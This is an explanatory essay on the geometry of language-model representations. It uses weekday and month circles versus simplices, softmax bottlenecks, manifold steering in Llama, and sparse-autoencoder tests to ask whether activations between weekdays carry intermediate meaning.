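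The positions of stars in the sky lie on a sphere, whose symmetries are rotations, and the predicted coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Other researchers had already found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed those activations and, in five of seven models, also found higher-frequency harmonics in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, the sphere matched the true sky with a mean cosine of 0.92.

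The evidence from text is weaker here. Four old stargazing guides gave a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. Storan and colleagues had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics already correlated with positions in the sky. In simulations, a corpus 32 to 64 times as large would match the model. This makes the textual explanation plausible but doesn't show that the model learned the positions this way. Storan and colleagues also stress that most families of words may have no such symmetry.

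### Equal co-occurrence gives a regular simplex

One symmetry is missing from both papers, and it is the one that matters for unordered categories. Suppose that any reordering of the values leaves the table unchanged. Every pair of different values must then have the same entry, b, and every value must have the same entry with itself, a. The table is

M = (a − b) I + b J,

where I is the identity matrix and J a matrix filled with ones. Multiply M by any vector whose entries add up to zero. J turns that vector into zero, so the result is the same vector times a − b. The vectors whose entries add up to zero fill n − 1 dimensions, and these are exactly the dimensions that remain after centring. All nonzero eigenvalues of the centred table are therefore equal. The squared distance between any two values is a + a − 2b = 2(a − b), which makes the shape a regular simplex (provided a is larger than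 b).

Storan and colleagues call the category geometry that Park and colleagues found "complementary, non-manifold structure", and Karkada and colleagues list the geometry of hierarchies among the things their theory does not explain. The calculation above narrows that gap by showing that the theory gives a regular simplex for the largest possible symmetry group, just as it gives a set of circles for shifts around a cycle. The calculation does not account for hierarchies, and real unordered categories will rarely meet its condition exactly. For example, "dog" probably appears in more sentences with "cat" than with "whale", which would move the corners for "dog" and "cat" closer together.

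Word statistics also give a reason for the corners to be equally far apart, which the theorem of Park and colleagues does not.

### A week that is both

Weekdays can lie anywhere between the two extremes. An invented example makes this concrete. Let a day have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with those two days away and 0.1 with those three days away. The table is circulant, so the formula for λ(k) applies:

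- λ(1) = 1 + 2(0.5 × 0.623 − 0.2 × 0.223 − 0.1 × 0.901) = 1.354
- λ(2) = 1 + 2(−0.5 × 0.223 − 0.2 × 0.901 + 0.1 × 0.623) = 0.542
- λ(3) = 1 + 2(−0.5 × 0.901 + 0.2 × 0.623 − 0.1 × 0.223) = 0.304

Each value counts twice, once for the cosine and once for the sine, so the total variance is 4.4. The first plane holds 2.708 of it, or 62 per cent. The first plane would hold 33 per cent in a regular simplex and 100 per cent in a flat heptagon.

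No eigenvalue is zero, so the seven days span six dimensions and are the corners of a simplex. The simplex is irregular because the squared distance between two days is 2 minus twice their similarity, which puts days one, two and three apart at distances of 1, 1.26 and 1.34. Neighbouring days are closest, so the order of the week is preserved, but Thursday is hardly further from Monday than Wednesday is, a difference that would be clear on a heptagon.

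The result depends heavily on the diagonal entries, which pair each day with itself. Adding the same amount to all of them raises all the eigenvalues equally, as if each day also had its own separate axis. Raising the diagonal entries from 1 to 2 lowers the first plane's share to 45 per cent. Lowering them to 0.696 reduces the third pair of eigenvalues to zero and raises the share to 82 per cent. The days then span only four dimensions, so they no longer form a simplex.

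In the Wikipedia data, the months follow the exponential curve everywhere except on the diagonal. Karkada and colleagues argue that this exception is harmless because adding a constant to all eigenvalues leaves their order unchanged. The order determines which waves come first, but the added constant still changes how flat the shape is.

### What plots and whitening do to it

The table shows how dropping some dimensions or rescaling them changes the same seven points. Distances are relative to the distance between neighbouring days.

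| What one keeps | Share of variance kept | Distances at gaps of 1, 2 and 3 days | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plane | 62% | 1 : 1.80 : 2.25 | Regular heptagon |
| First two planes | 86% | 1 : 1.51 : 1.54 | Seven points in four dimensions, not a simplex |
| All three planes | 100% | 1 : 1.26 : 1.34 | Irregular simplex |
| All three planes, whitened | 100% | 1 : 1 : 1 | Regular simplex |

A plot of the first two principal components shows a perfect heptagon. The plot represents the largest plane accurately, but it exaggerates how far apart distant days are relative to neighbouring ones, because the omitted planes account for a larger share of the distance between neighbours. In this example, the first plane accounts for 29 per cent of the squared distance from Monday to Tuesday, but 82 per cent of that from Monday to Thursday. The shares of variance beside the axes are therefore as important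 as the plot itself.

By contrast, whitening the seven points by their own covariance makes all the distances between them equal, as it does for any simplex, so the distances no longer show the order of the week. Someone would therefore report the same points as a circle or a regular simplex, depending on whether they saw only the plot or only the whitened distances.

Whitening by the covariance of the whole vocabulary, as Park and colleagues do, can distort a category in less obvious ways. Suppose the vocabulary's standard deviation is twice as large along the first plane as along the others, because the use of many words varies over the week. Whitening then halves the coordinates in that plane, which lowers its eigenvalue from 1.354 to 0.339, below that of the second plane. The two largest components would still show a regular heptagon, but with the days in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday,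 Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Monday would now be closer to Thursday than to Tuesday.

In the word-vector theory, this effect is systematic. A word's coordinate is φ(i) × √|λ|, and whitening the whole vocabulary cancels √|λ|, the factor that made slow waves larger than fast ones. If there were as many dimensions as words, only the entries φ(i) would remain, and all word vectors would be perpendicular and equally long. Any set of words would then form a regular simplex, whether it was the months or a nonsense category.

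However, we can't assume that the unwhitened coordinates are the true ones. The usual version of word2vec learns two kinds of vector for each word, and scores a pair of words by the dot product of one word's first vector and the other word's second vector. As with the softmax, these scores do not determine the coordinates. Karkada and colleagues get definite radii by assuming that training starts from random vectors of a particular kind. The frequencies in the text determine the waves and the number of dimensions, but the relative sizes of the circles also depend on how the model was trained.

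### Room for the fast waves

The table above suggests that a model with too few dimensions for every wave will keep the circle and lose the simplex. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, observed something close to this in small networks. They trained autoencoders, which pass a list of numbers through a narrow layer and learn to rebuild it. Each list recorded which of 12 made-up months occurred in a document, and neighbouring months tended to occur together. The networks could also set negative outputs to zero, which can remove small errors.

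With fewer than six dimensions, the vectors of the twelve months followed the circle in the data. With six to ten dimensions, the months formed pairs of vectors pointing in opposite directions, and the network zeroed out the negative signal that each month caused in its partner. With twelve dimensions, each month had its own perpendicular axis. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length end at the corners of a regular simplex, though Prieto and colleagues describe this arrangement as the disappearance of structure. The same data thus produced a circle or a simplex, depending on the number of dimensions.

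*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that the vectors for independent, equally important features spread out into uniform polyhedra, because any overlap between them is noise. It also noted that correlations distort these shapes. Prieto and colleagues add that overlap between correlated features can help. In networks trained on passages of Wikipedia, "December" partly activates "Christmas", which is usually correct when both are in the passage. The contributions of all twelve months to "Christmas" almost cancel when added together.

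The months formed a circle in a Wikipedia network with 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words. In larger networks their vectors became nearly perpendicular, while Roman numerals were still in order. Penalising large weights, as language model training usually does, favoured arrangements based on correlations, because words that share directions can have shorter vectors. The arrangement therefore depends on several things, including the number of dimensions, how common the words are and how strongly they correlate. A language model has thousands of dimensions, but it uses them to represent far more than the months.

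Circles can also arise without correlations. Networks trained on modular addition develop them even if no number appears with any other more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features. The network's computation requires the sine and cosine of an angle, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Presence-coding features only record whether something is there, and they form a circle only if the data are correlated and space is limited. Comparing the shape with the correlations in the text can distinguish the two. The shapes for months and weekdays match those correlations, which favours a statistical origin but does not rule out that some models also use the angle.

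### "Monday or Thursday, not Tuesday"

The dimensions that a plot leaves out can strongly affect the output. Suppose a text says a clinic opens only on Mondays and Thursdays, then continues "The next free appointment is on". A good prediction gives Monday and Thursday a probability of about 50 per cent each.

If the unembedding vectors of the seven days form a flat heptagon, no activation can produce this. Any part that the seven vectors share adds the same amount to every score and changes nothing between the days. What remains is a single wave:

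score of day j = r cos(θ − 51.4° × j), counting Monday as 0,

where θ is the direction of the activation in the plane and r depends on its length. A single wave has one peak, so the days with the highest scores always form an unbroken run. Monday and Thursday score equally in only two directions. Halfway between them, Tuesday and Wednesday score higher. In the opposite direction, Tuesday and Wednesday come last, but now Saturday is on top, followed by Friday and Sunday. For any value of r, if Monday and Thursday are equally probable, they get at most 30 per cent between them. Of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven days, a flat heptagon allows 14.

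Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, proved a general version of this. Their example is a jester who debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first. By the word-vector analogy, *king* plus *woman* roughly equals *queen* plus *man*. If the equation holds exactly, the scores satisfy it too, so *king* and *woman* can't both score higher than *queen* and *man*. GPT-2 gives *king* a probability of 70 per cent, *queen* 15 and *woman* only 5. The theorem says that if a set of words has vectors that are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a plane through the origin, some subset of those words can never take the top places with positive scores.

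*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described how a softmax with too few dimensions cannot express every distribution over the vocabulary. Chang and McCallum argue that a larger model has the same problem if the vectors for the relevant words still lie in a small subspace. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) attributes the problem to using the same unembedding vectors in every context. The problem differs from having a word that can never be the most probable, which *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) found to be uncommon. When the days of the week form a heptagon, each day can be the most probable, and only certain combinations of days are impossible.

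A second circle, on which the days go round twice as fast, is enough for any pair. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, proved this for classifiers that switch each label on or off separately: with waves of up to k turns, they can select any k labels. The construction carries over to a softmax. Let t be a day's angle on the first circle and give it the score

−(1 − cos(t − Monday)) × (1 − cos(t − Thursday)).

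This expression is zero for Monday and Thursday and negative for the other five days. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only a constant and waves that complete one or two cycles over the week, so a four-dimensional activation can produce it. Multiplying the expression by ten gives Monday and Thursday a probability of more than 49 per cent each.

In four dimensions, the seven vectors still do not form a simplex, and some predictions remain impossible. Predicting "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" requires a score that rises and falls three times in one trip around the week, which takes a third circle. With all three circles, the seven vectors are the corners of a simplex, so any set of probabilities over the days is possible.

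In the invented week with eigenvalues of 1.354, 0.542 and 0.304, the "Monday or Thursday" pattern therefore depends on the smaller planes. The first plane contains only 4 per cent of the variance of the required scores, while the second contains 65 per cent and the third 31 per cent. Because those planes are smaller, the activation must be about 1.4 times as long as for "Monday or Tuesday" to have the same effect. The flatter the simplex, the longer the activation must be. Chang and McCallum similarly prove that, when vectors are only approximately dependent, the length of the activation and the size of the deviation limit how far the favoured words' scores can exceed the others.

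A model that has to predict arbitrary combinations of days would therefore benefit from unembedding vectors that do not all lie in one plane, even though the days have a cyclic order. This argument does not apply to activations in earlier layers, because later layers can turn a position on a flat circle into any pattern of scores. A model can therefore have a flat circle in its early layers and a simplex at its output.

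## Steering a model from one category value to another

To make a model that is about to answer "Monday" answer "Thursday" instead, researchers usually add the difference between the two days' centroids to the activation, either all at once or in small amounts. This moves the activation along a straight line from Monday towards Thursday.

The straight line from Monday to Thursday is an edge if the days of the week form a regular simplex, and the path through Tuesday and Wednesday is three times as long. If the days are instead evenly spaced around a circle, the line cuts through the interior, and the arc through Tuesday and Wednesday is only 38 per cent longer than the line.

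### Two curves in Llama

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They took the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where the model has largely computed its answer. Each centroid was the average over all questions with the same correct answer, so Thursday's centroid represents the day the model is about to name, whichever day the question mentions.

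The researchers reduced the activations to 64 principal components and connected the centroids in order with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through each one. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities of all the values, with one extra class for every other token. They compared these distributions by Hellinger distance:

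d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the model always gave its answer a probability of 1, the outputs for any two days would be at distance 1 and all the outputs together would form a regular simplex. They form a loop because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days. For example, if the right day always gets 80 per cent and each of its neighbours 10 per cent, the outputs for days one, two and three steps apart are at distances of 0.66, 0.95 and 1. The first two principal components of these outputs capture 71 per cent of the variance and show a regular heptagon, but the seven outputs are still the corners of an irregular simplex.

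Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When Wurgaft and colleagues used straight-line distances between activations, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters, and 0.36 for ages.

The high correlations are weak evidence for a curve, because connecting the corners of a regular simplex in calendar order would also give a correlation close to 1. The low correlations are more informative. If ages lay on a straight line, both ways of measuring would give the same result, so the correlation of 0.36 rules out a straight line.

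### Two routes from Monday to Thursday

For each pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line. They put each point into the model in place of the activation for 16 different questions and averaged the outputs.

Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring values. Near the middle of some straight paths, an unrelated token became more probable than any of the values. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, attributes these effects to the straight line cutting across the circle.

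However, a flat circle does not predict a direct jump from Monday to Thursday. Close to the output, each day's score changes at a roughly constant rate along a straight path, so its score at the midpoint is about the average of its scores at the two ends. On a flat heptagon, Tuesday and Wednesday therefore score highest at the midpoint, as in the earlier calculation.

The invented week from the previous section, which is both a loop and a simplex, gives the opposite result. If the scores are proportional to that week's similarities, Monday's average is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and Tuesday's is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. With the scores multiplied by ten, as for the heptagon, Monday and Thursday each get about 41 per cent of the probability at the midpoint, and Tuesday and Wednesday each get about 5 per cent. Neither Tuesday nor Wednesday is the most likely day at any point along the path.

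A direct jump therefore suggests that the days are closer to a simplex than to a flat circle in the dimensions that matter for the output, even though a plot shows a loop. This reasoning is only approximate, because four more layers follow layer 28. It also does not explain why unrelated tokens gain probability. This may happen because straight paths shorten the part of the activation that distinguishes the days. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, that part would have 22 per cent of its original length if the days formed a regular heptagon, and 65 per cent if they formed a regular simplex.

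Some jumps may have another cause. Goodfire also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and steered its representation of the car's position. The car moved smoothly up the hill when they steered along the curve, but blurred and then jumped when they steered along a straight line. According to Goodfire, some straight paths cross regions the network cannot handle, while others run into the activation for a different position, so the car appears there.

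### Measuring naturalness

To compare the routes numerically, Wurgaft and colleagues defined an energy that is low when the outputs resemble the model's usual ones. At each of the 50 points on a path, they found the distribution q on the output curve closest to the model's output p. The energy is the sum of the distances −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) over these points.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce the outputs along a path on the output curve. The search started from the straight line between the two centroids and used no information about the activation curve. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed that curve, using an R² where 1 is a perfect match.

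| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match to the curve, path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Match to the curve, straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve reduced the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average, but part of that reduction comes from how the comparison is set up. The activation curve passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the output curve passes through the average outputs for the same days. Any path through the centroids in order will therefore produce outputs close to the output curve at each centroid, even if the centroids are the corners of a regular simplex. The real test is between neighbouring centroids, where the outputs changed smoothly, although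 Gupta and colleagues later found that they change in steps when steering at layer 2.

Under this energy measure, switching directly from Monday to Thursday also counts as unnatural. An output split evenly between the two days is 0.35 away from one that gives either day with certainty. For weekdays, even the straight path averages only about 0.02 per point, so most of it must produce fairly ordinary outputs. For ages the average is 0.27, so much of the straight path produces outputs far from the model's usual answers.

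Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components of each prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages, which erased everything specific to the prompt. Some of the extra energy may come from that loss rather than from the straight route. Steering in a straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

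The reverse experiment avoids some of these problems because nothing in the search directly favoured the activation curve. But its targets included outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the search had to find activations that produce those answers. If the days formed a simplex, the search would likewise have had to leave the edge and move towards the Tuesday and Wednesday corners. The result therefore shows that the model's usual activations for those days are close to the ones the optimiser found, but not that the days form a continuous curve. For ages, the match was only moderate. For every category except weekdays, the researchers also penalised unusual vector lengths to stop the optimiser from relying on very long activations.

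### Whether the path should pass through Tuesday

The path from Monday to Thursday matters when a researcher steers only part of the way or does not know how strongly to steer. To replace Monday with Thursday completely, the researcher can ignore the path and substitute Thursday's centroid directly.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues describe an ideal for such cases that steering along the curve does not meet. For the prompt "He is my", changing male to female should move probability from *father* to *mother* without changing the probability of *friend*. By the same standard, weekday steering should move probability directly from Monday to Thursday and leave Tuesday's unchanged. Halfway along the curve, however, most of the probability is on days other than Monday and Thursday.

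Their method, dual steering, adds the steering direction to the expected unembedding vector instead of to the activation. For a small step of size ε in the direction β, the change Δλ in the activation has to satisfy

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = ε β,

where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the model is almost certain of Monday, these vectors hardly vary in the direction of Thursday, and the equation may have no solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the covariance in every direction. The first steps then make the model less certain, after which the probability can move to the target.

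Dual steering provably disturbs the rest of the distribution as little as possible, provided that a linear probe measures the concept perfectly and the concept varies independently of everything else. In a test on Gemma 3 4B, the goal was to change the next verb to the third person after a text ending with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Partway through, straight steering gave a lot of probability to the word *to*, while dual steering moved probability from *maintain* and *operate* to *maintains* and *operates*.

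These experiments covered only two-valued concepts and the final activation. Straight steering also often did well when its direction was the difference between two average activations, the usual way to steer between centroids. The experiments therefore do not show that straight steering from Monday to Thursday would disturb other tokens.

The better route depends on what the halfway point should mean. Halfway from age 36 to age 91 is naturally an age in the early sixties, so a path through the intermediate ages makes sense. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar example, steering a model whose predictions follow a bell curve from a mean of 300 towards one of 700. On the straight path, the predictions were much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while on the curved path they kept roughly the same spread.

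Halfway from Monday to Thursday can mean the point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which is what the curve gives. It can also mean even odds of Monday and Thursday, as for a clinic that opens only on those two days, and a mixture of the two outputs gives that. For mammals and fish, only the mixture makes sense. If someone drew a smooth curve from mammal through bird and reptile to fish, the model would probably name the classes in that order, but the order would be that person's choice.

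A model's certainty can also vary separately from the day it gives as an answer. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions for Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the model, by how many days they added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The model was less certain when it had to add more days, and the activations for each group formed a separate circle, with the circles stacked like a cylinder. Moving around a circle changed the day but kept the certainty roughly the same.

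The order can also come from the prompt. In another experiment, the team assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The words' activations formed a curved sheet that reflected the grid. Steering along one direction of the sheet moved the predicted position sideways across the grid but not up or down, whereas steering in a straight line again made it jump. These words have no natural order, so an arrangement that supports gradual steering need not be a permanent property of a category.

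### Colours and temperatures

The case for passing through intermediate values is strongest for continuous quantities. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for curved arrangements at the last token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They assigned each concept a shape:

| Concept | Shape |
|---|---|
| Temperature, age, formality, sentence length | Open line, often bent |
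| Political bias | One continuous dimension |
| Days | Circle |
| Years | Helix |
| Colours | Bowl-shaped surface, with hue around it and lightness as a second dimension |
| Geographical coordinates | Tree |

They inferred the shapes from plots of principal components, which can make almost any ordered data look like a smooth curve. In a footnote, they describe their use of the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope", and leave open whether real activations meet the strict definition.

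To test whether the arrangements affect the output, the researchers sorted the values of each concept into five to ten groups and moved the model's activations in straight lines from one group's centroid to the next. For temperature, they used the prompt "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is", with a number in place of {f}, and tracked the probabilities of words from *freezing* and *cold* to *hot* and *burning*. For colours, they gave the model a colour's hexadecimal code and tracked the probabilities of colour names. In both cases, the probabilities changed smoothly and in a sensible order.

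This shows that steering along a straight line works over short distances. The path was made of straight segments, like the edges of a polytope, so the smooth outputs are not evidence that the activations between the centroids lie on a smooth curve. Bhalla and colleagues do not report comparing this path with a single straight line from the coldest group to the hottest, which would have tested whether the bend matters.

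### Curves in pieces

The shape also affects how well sparse autoencoders can describe a category. A simplex suits them because, if each corner has its own direction, the autoencoder needs only one active feature to represent Monday with certainty and two to represent a blend of Monday and Thursday. The seven days of the week need seven directions, each with an obvious label. This follows from the geometry rather than from an experiment.

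Directions can represent a curve in more ways. A circle lies in a plane, so three directions are enough to rebuild every point on it from positive amounts (or two, if negative amounts are allowed). None of them would correspond to a particular value. Bhalla and colleagues call this "capture", because a small group of directions contains the whole curve. Each direction can instead cover its own short stretch of the curve, which they call "shattering". "Dilution" falls between the two, with many directions covering overlapping stretches and several active at once.

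In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama and counted how many features each needed to rebuild the curves. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions a curve occupied, so the autoencoders had diluted each curve across more features than it needed. For temperature, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" responded at one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat responded at the other. For calendar years, some features responded to a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

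Features for individual weekdays also appeared, but they do not help decide between a circle and a simplex, because seven separate clusters can each have their own direction whether they lie on a circle or at the corners of a simplex.

Dilution also makes curves harder to find. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping features that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues tested this approach on nine features, the three most relevant to each of colours, days and temperature, and it failed to separate the three concepts. Grouping features by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked much better. The test was small, but it suggests that a search based on direction could miss many curves, which may help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable examples.

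Whether steering with individual features works can depend on the shape of the category. To move from Monday to Thursday on a simplex, a researcher can turn down the Monday feature and turn up the Thursday feature by the same amount. On a diluted temperature curve, turning up the feature for extreme heat leaves the features for milder weather active, so the activation moves off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with individual features is often unreliable, though they did not test the explanation directly. To stay on the curve, a researcher would have to adjust a group of features together, by amounts that vary with the temperature.

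## Whether anything lies between the weekdays

Saying that the weekdays lie on a circle can mean any of three things:

- The seven centroids form a circle in calendar order.
- Text also leads the model to produce activations between the centroids.
- Those activations mean something intermediate, such as late on Monday, and the model uses them that way.

The evidence that the centroids form a circle is strong, but it doesn't settle the other two claims. Whoever fits the curve supplies the parts between the centroids.

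Engels and colleagues' plots showed the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours, so they looked for activations in the gaps. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the first two principal components for the plain day names. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time. The test did not include phrases unrelated to time, and it did not show whether the shift affects the model's predictions.

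### Steps around the circle

Gupta and colleagues tested both points and several others, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", used each with all seven days, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids. They steered the layer-2 activation at the weekday token by subtracting the centroid of the day in the sentence and adding a point on the curve, which changes the day but keeps everything else in the activation. They measured how much the output probabilities and the layer-28 activation changed at the full stop.

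Steps near a weekday changed the response very little, while steps of the same size in the gaps between weekdays changed it a lot, so the response had seven plateaus. On a continuous scale, equal steps should have roughly equal effects. The contrast grew from layer to layer. A softmax can turn a steady change in scores into a sudden change in probabilities, but it cannot fully explain the plateaus, because they also appeared in the layer-28 activation.

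The steps appeared both after questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and at the end of the train sentences. The seven weekday names get 74 per cent of the probability after such questions, which might itself force the model into seven separate states, but only 2 per cent at the end of the train sentences.

Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. This qualifies the result of Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered at that layer and saw probability shift gradually from one day to the next. Layer 28 is so close to the output that the scores follow the activation fairly directly, so a smooth path gives smooth outputs whether or not the model ever uses the points between the days.

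The two experiments steered at different tokens as well as different layers. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at the last token, where the activation represents the day the model is about to name, while Gupta and colleagues steered at the weekday token, where it represents the day in the question. For these questions, no single token allows a fair comparison of early and late layers. Steering at the last token had no effect before about layer 18, because the activation there did not yet represent the answer, and steering at the weekday token no longer worked by layer 22. The smooth result therefore still holds for the model's answers, but it is not evidence that the day in the question lies on a continuous scale.

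### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity at individual points. They used the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the layer-28 activation changes per unit of change in each coordinate at layer 2. Their measure was the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries, which combines the sensitivity to small changes in all directions. They calculated it at 56 positions around the circle and at 17 distances from the centre, up to 1.6 times the radius.

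Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. They extended outward past the circle, so the sensitivity map looks like a wheel with seven spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between weekdays than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
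| A random direction perpendicular to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only along the curve, the direction in which one day changes into the next. It is 12 per cent in Llama across all directions together, and in GPT-2 XL there is almost no effect except along the curve.

Drawing on earlier work, Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is of a kind that real text produces. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually changed the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output barely changed within large regions and changed abruptly at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. The blog post *Activation plateaus where and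 how they emerge* describes the same pattern, with little effect along most of the path and a sudden change somewhere in the middle.

Such a boundary between Monday and Tuesday reveals little about weekdays in particular if most pairs of real activations have one. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that most do, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They picked random tokens from web pages and other documents and drew a circle around the origin through the activations of two of them. They then moved the input around the circle and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. The output changed slowly near each activation and quickly at a barrier in between. Artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones usually had no such barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from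 artificial ones almost perfectly in all the models they tested.

The seven minima are therefore good evidence that the model treats the centroids as typical activations and the gaps as atypical, but weaker evidence that weekdays differ from continuous quantities such as ages or temperatures. Showing that would require finding a continuous quantity with no barrier between neighbouring values. Using layer 2 may also favour a discrete result, because activations this early in the model probably still depend mostly on which word the token is, and no word lies between *Monday* and *Tuesday*.

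Gupta and colleagues say that the cause of the low-sensitivity regions is still unclear, as is whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations from real text. Part of the effect comes from the seven days having separate output tokens. When the researchers removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output, the changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores rose and fell most regularly, once for each day, were not weekday names, and their unembedding vectors were no closer to those of weekday names than random tokens' vectors were.

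Gupta and colleagues also had to choose a curve, and they used the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues. A different curve between the same centroids might be less sensitive. Gupta and colleagues reply that this uncertainty affects anyone who interprets a fitted curve.

### Late on Monday

Sensitivity shows how the model responds to artificial points between the days, but not whether any text produces such points. Text that mentions a time of day is the obvious candidate. If a full day took up one seventh of the circle, each hour would cover about 2 degrees, and midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon.

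Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times. The time has to come first because the activation at *Monday* cannot depend on later words. In these activations, the largest principal component represented the time and the next two represented the day. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

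The small remainder followed the pattern that Engels and colleagues had seen. Early times moved a day towards the previous one and late times moved it towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. On the scale above, that shift is about three hours, so even the latest time of day stayed far from the midpoint between two days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

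The researchers then tested whether the model uses such shifts. They gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated an average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. If position on the circle represented time, moving Wednesday halfway to Thursday should change the prediction by about twelve hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving Wednesday in a random direction also had a negligible effect.

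The model did respond to a third direction. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between activations for late and early times, removed the part that ran along the circle, and steered by the same distance as before. The predicted time moved 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. The weekday token can therefore carry time information that affects the prediction, but not through its position on the circle.

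This greatly weakens the case that the circle is a continuous scale of time. The shift in the plot by Engels and colleagues is real, but words about the weather can cause a shift of the same size, and moving much further along the circle does not change the hour. Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and this test used Llama, so the two models may differ.

### Weekdays in web pages

Something other than time of day could fill the gaps. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of them to find the plane of the circle at layer 28 and projected the other 32,799 onto that plane.

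The gaps between weekdays at first appeared to be full of activations. The activations for a single day typically lay 0.65 of the circle's radius from their centroid, while the centroids of neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. An activation from a sentence about Tuesday could easily land between the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids, or even on Wednesday's.

Much of this scatter came from differences between excerpts. The researchers made seven versions of each excerpt, each ending with a different weekday. One excerpt, for instance, ended with a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who "told reporters on Tuesday", and the other versions ended with *Monday*, *Wednesday* and so on. The seven activations for each excerpt formed roughly the same heptagon, with the same orientation, but its position varied between excerpts. When the researchers subtracted the average of each excerpt's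 seven activations from each of them, the typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared.

Context therefore mostly shifts all seven days together. If the excerpts had moved Tuesday towards Wednesday, as a later time should, the heptagon would have rotated, and subtracting the average would not have removed the rotation. Some scatter remains, but the midpoint between two neighbouring days is about 0.45 from each, roughly twice the typical scatter distance.

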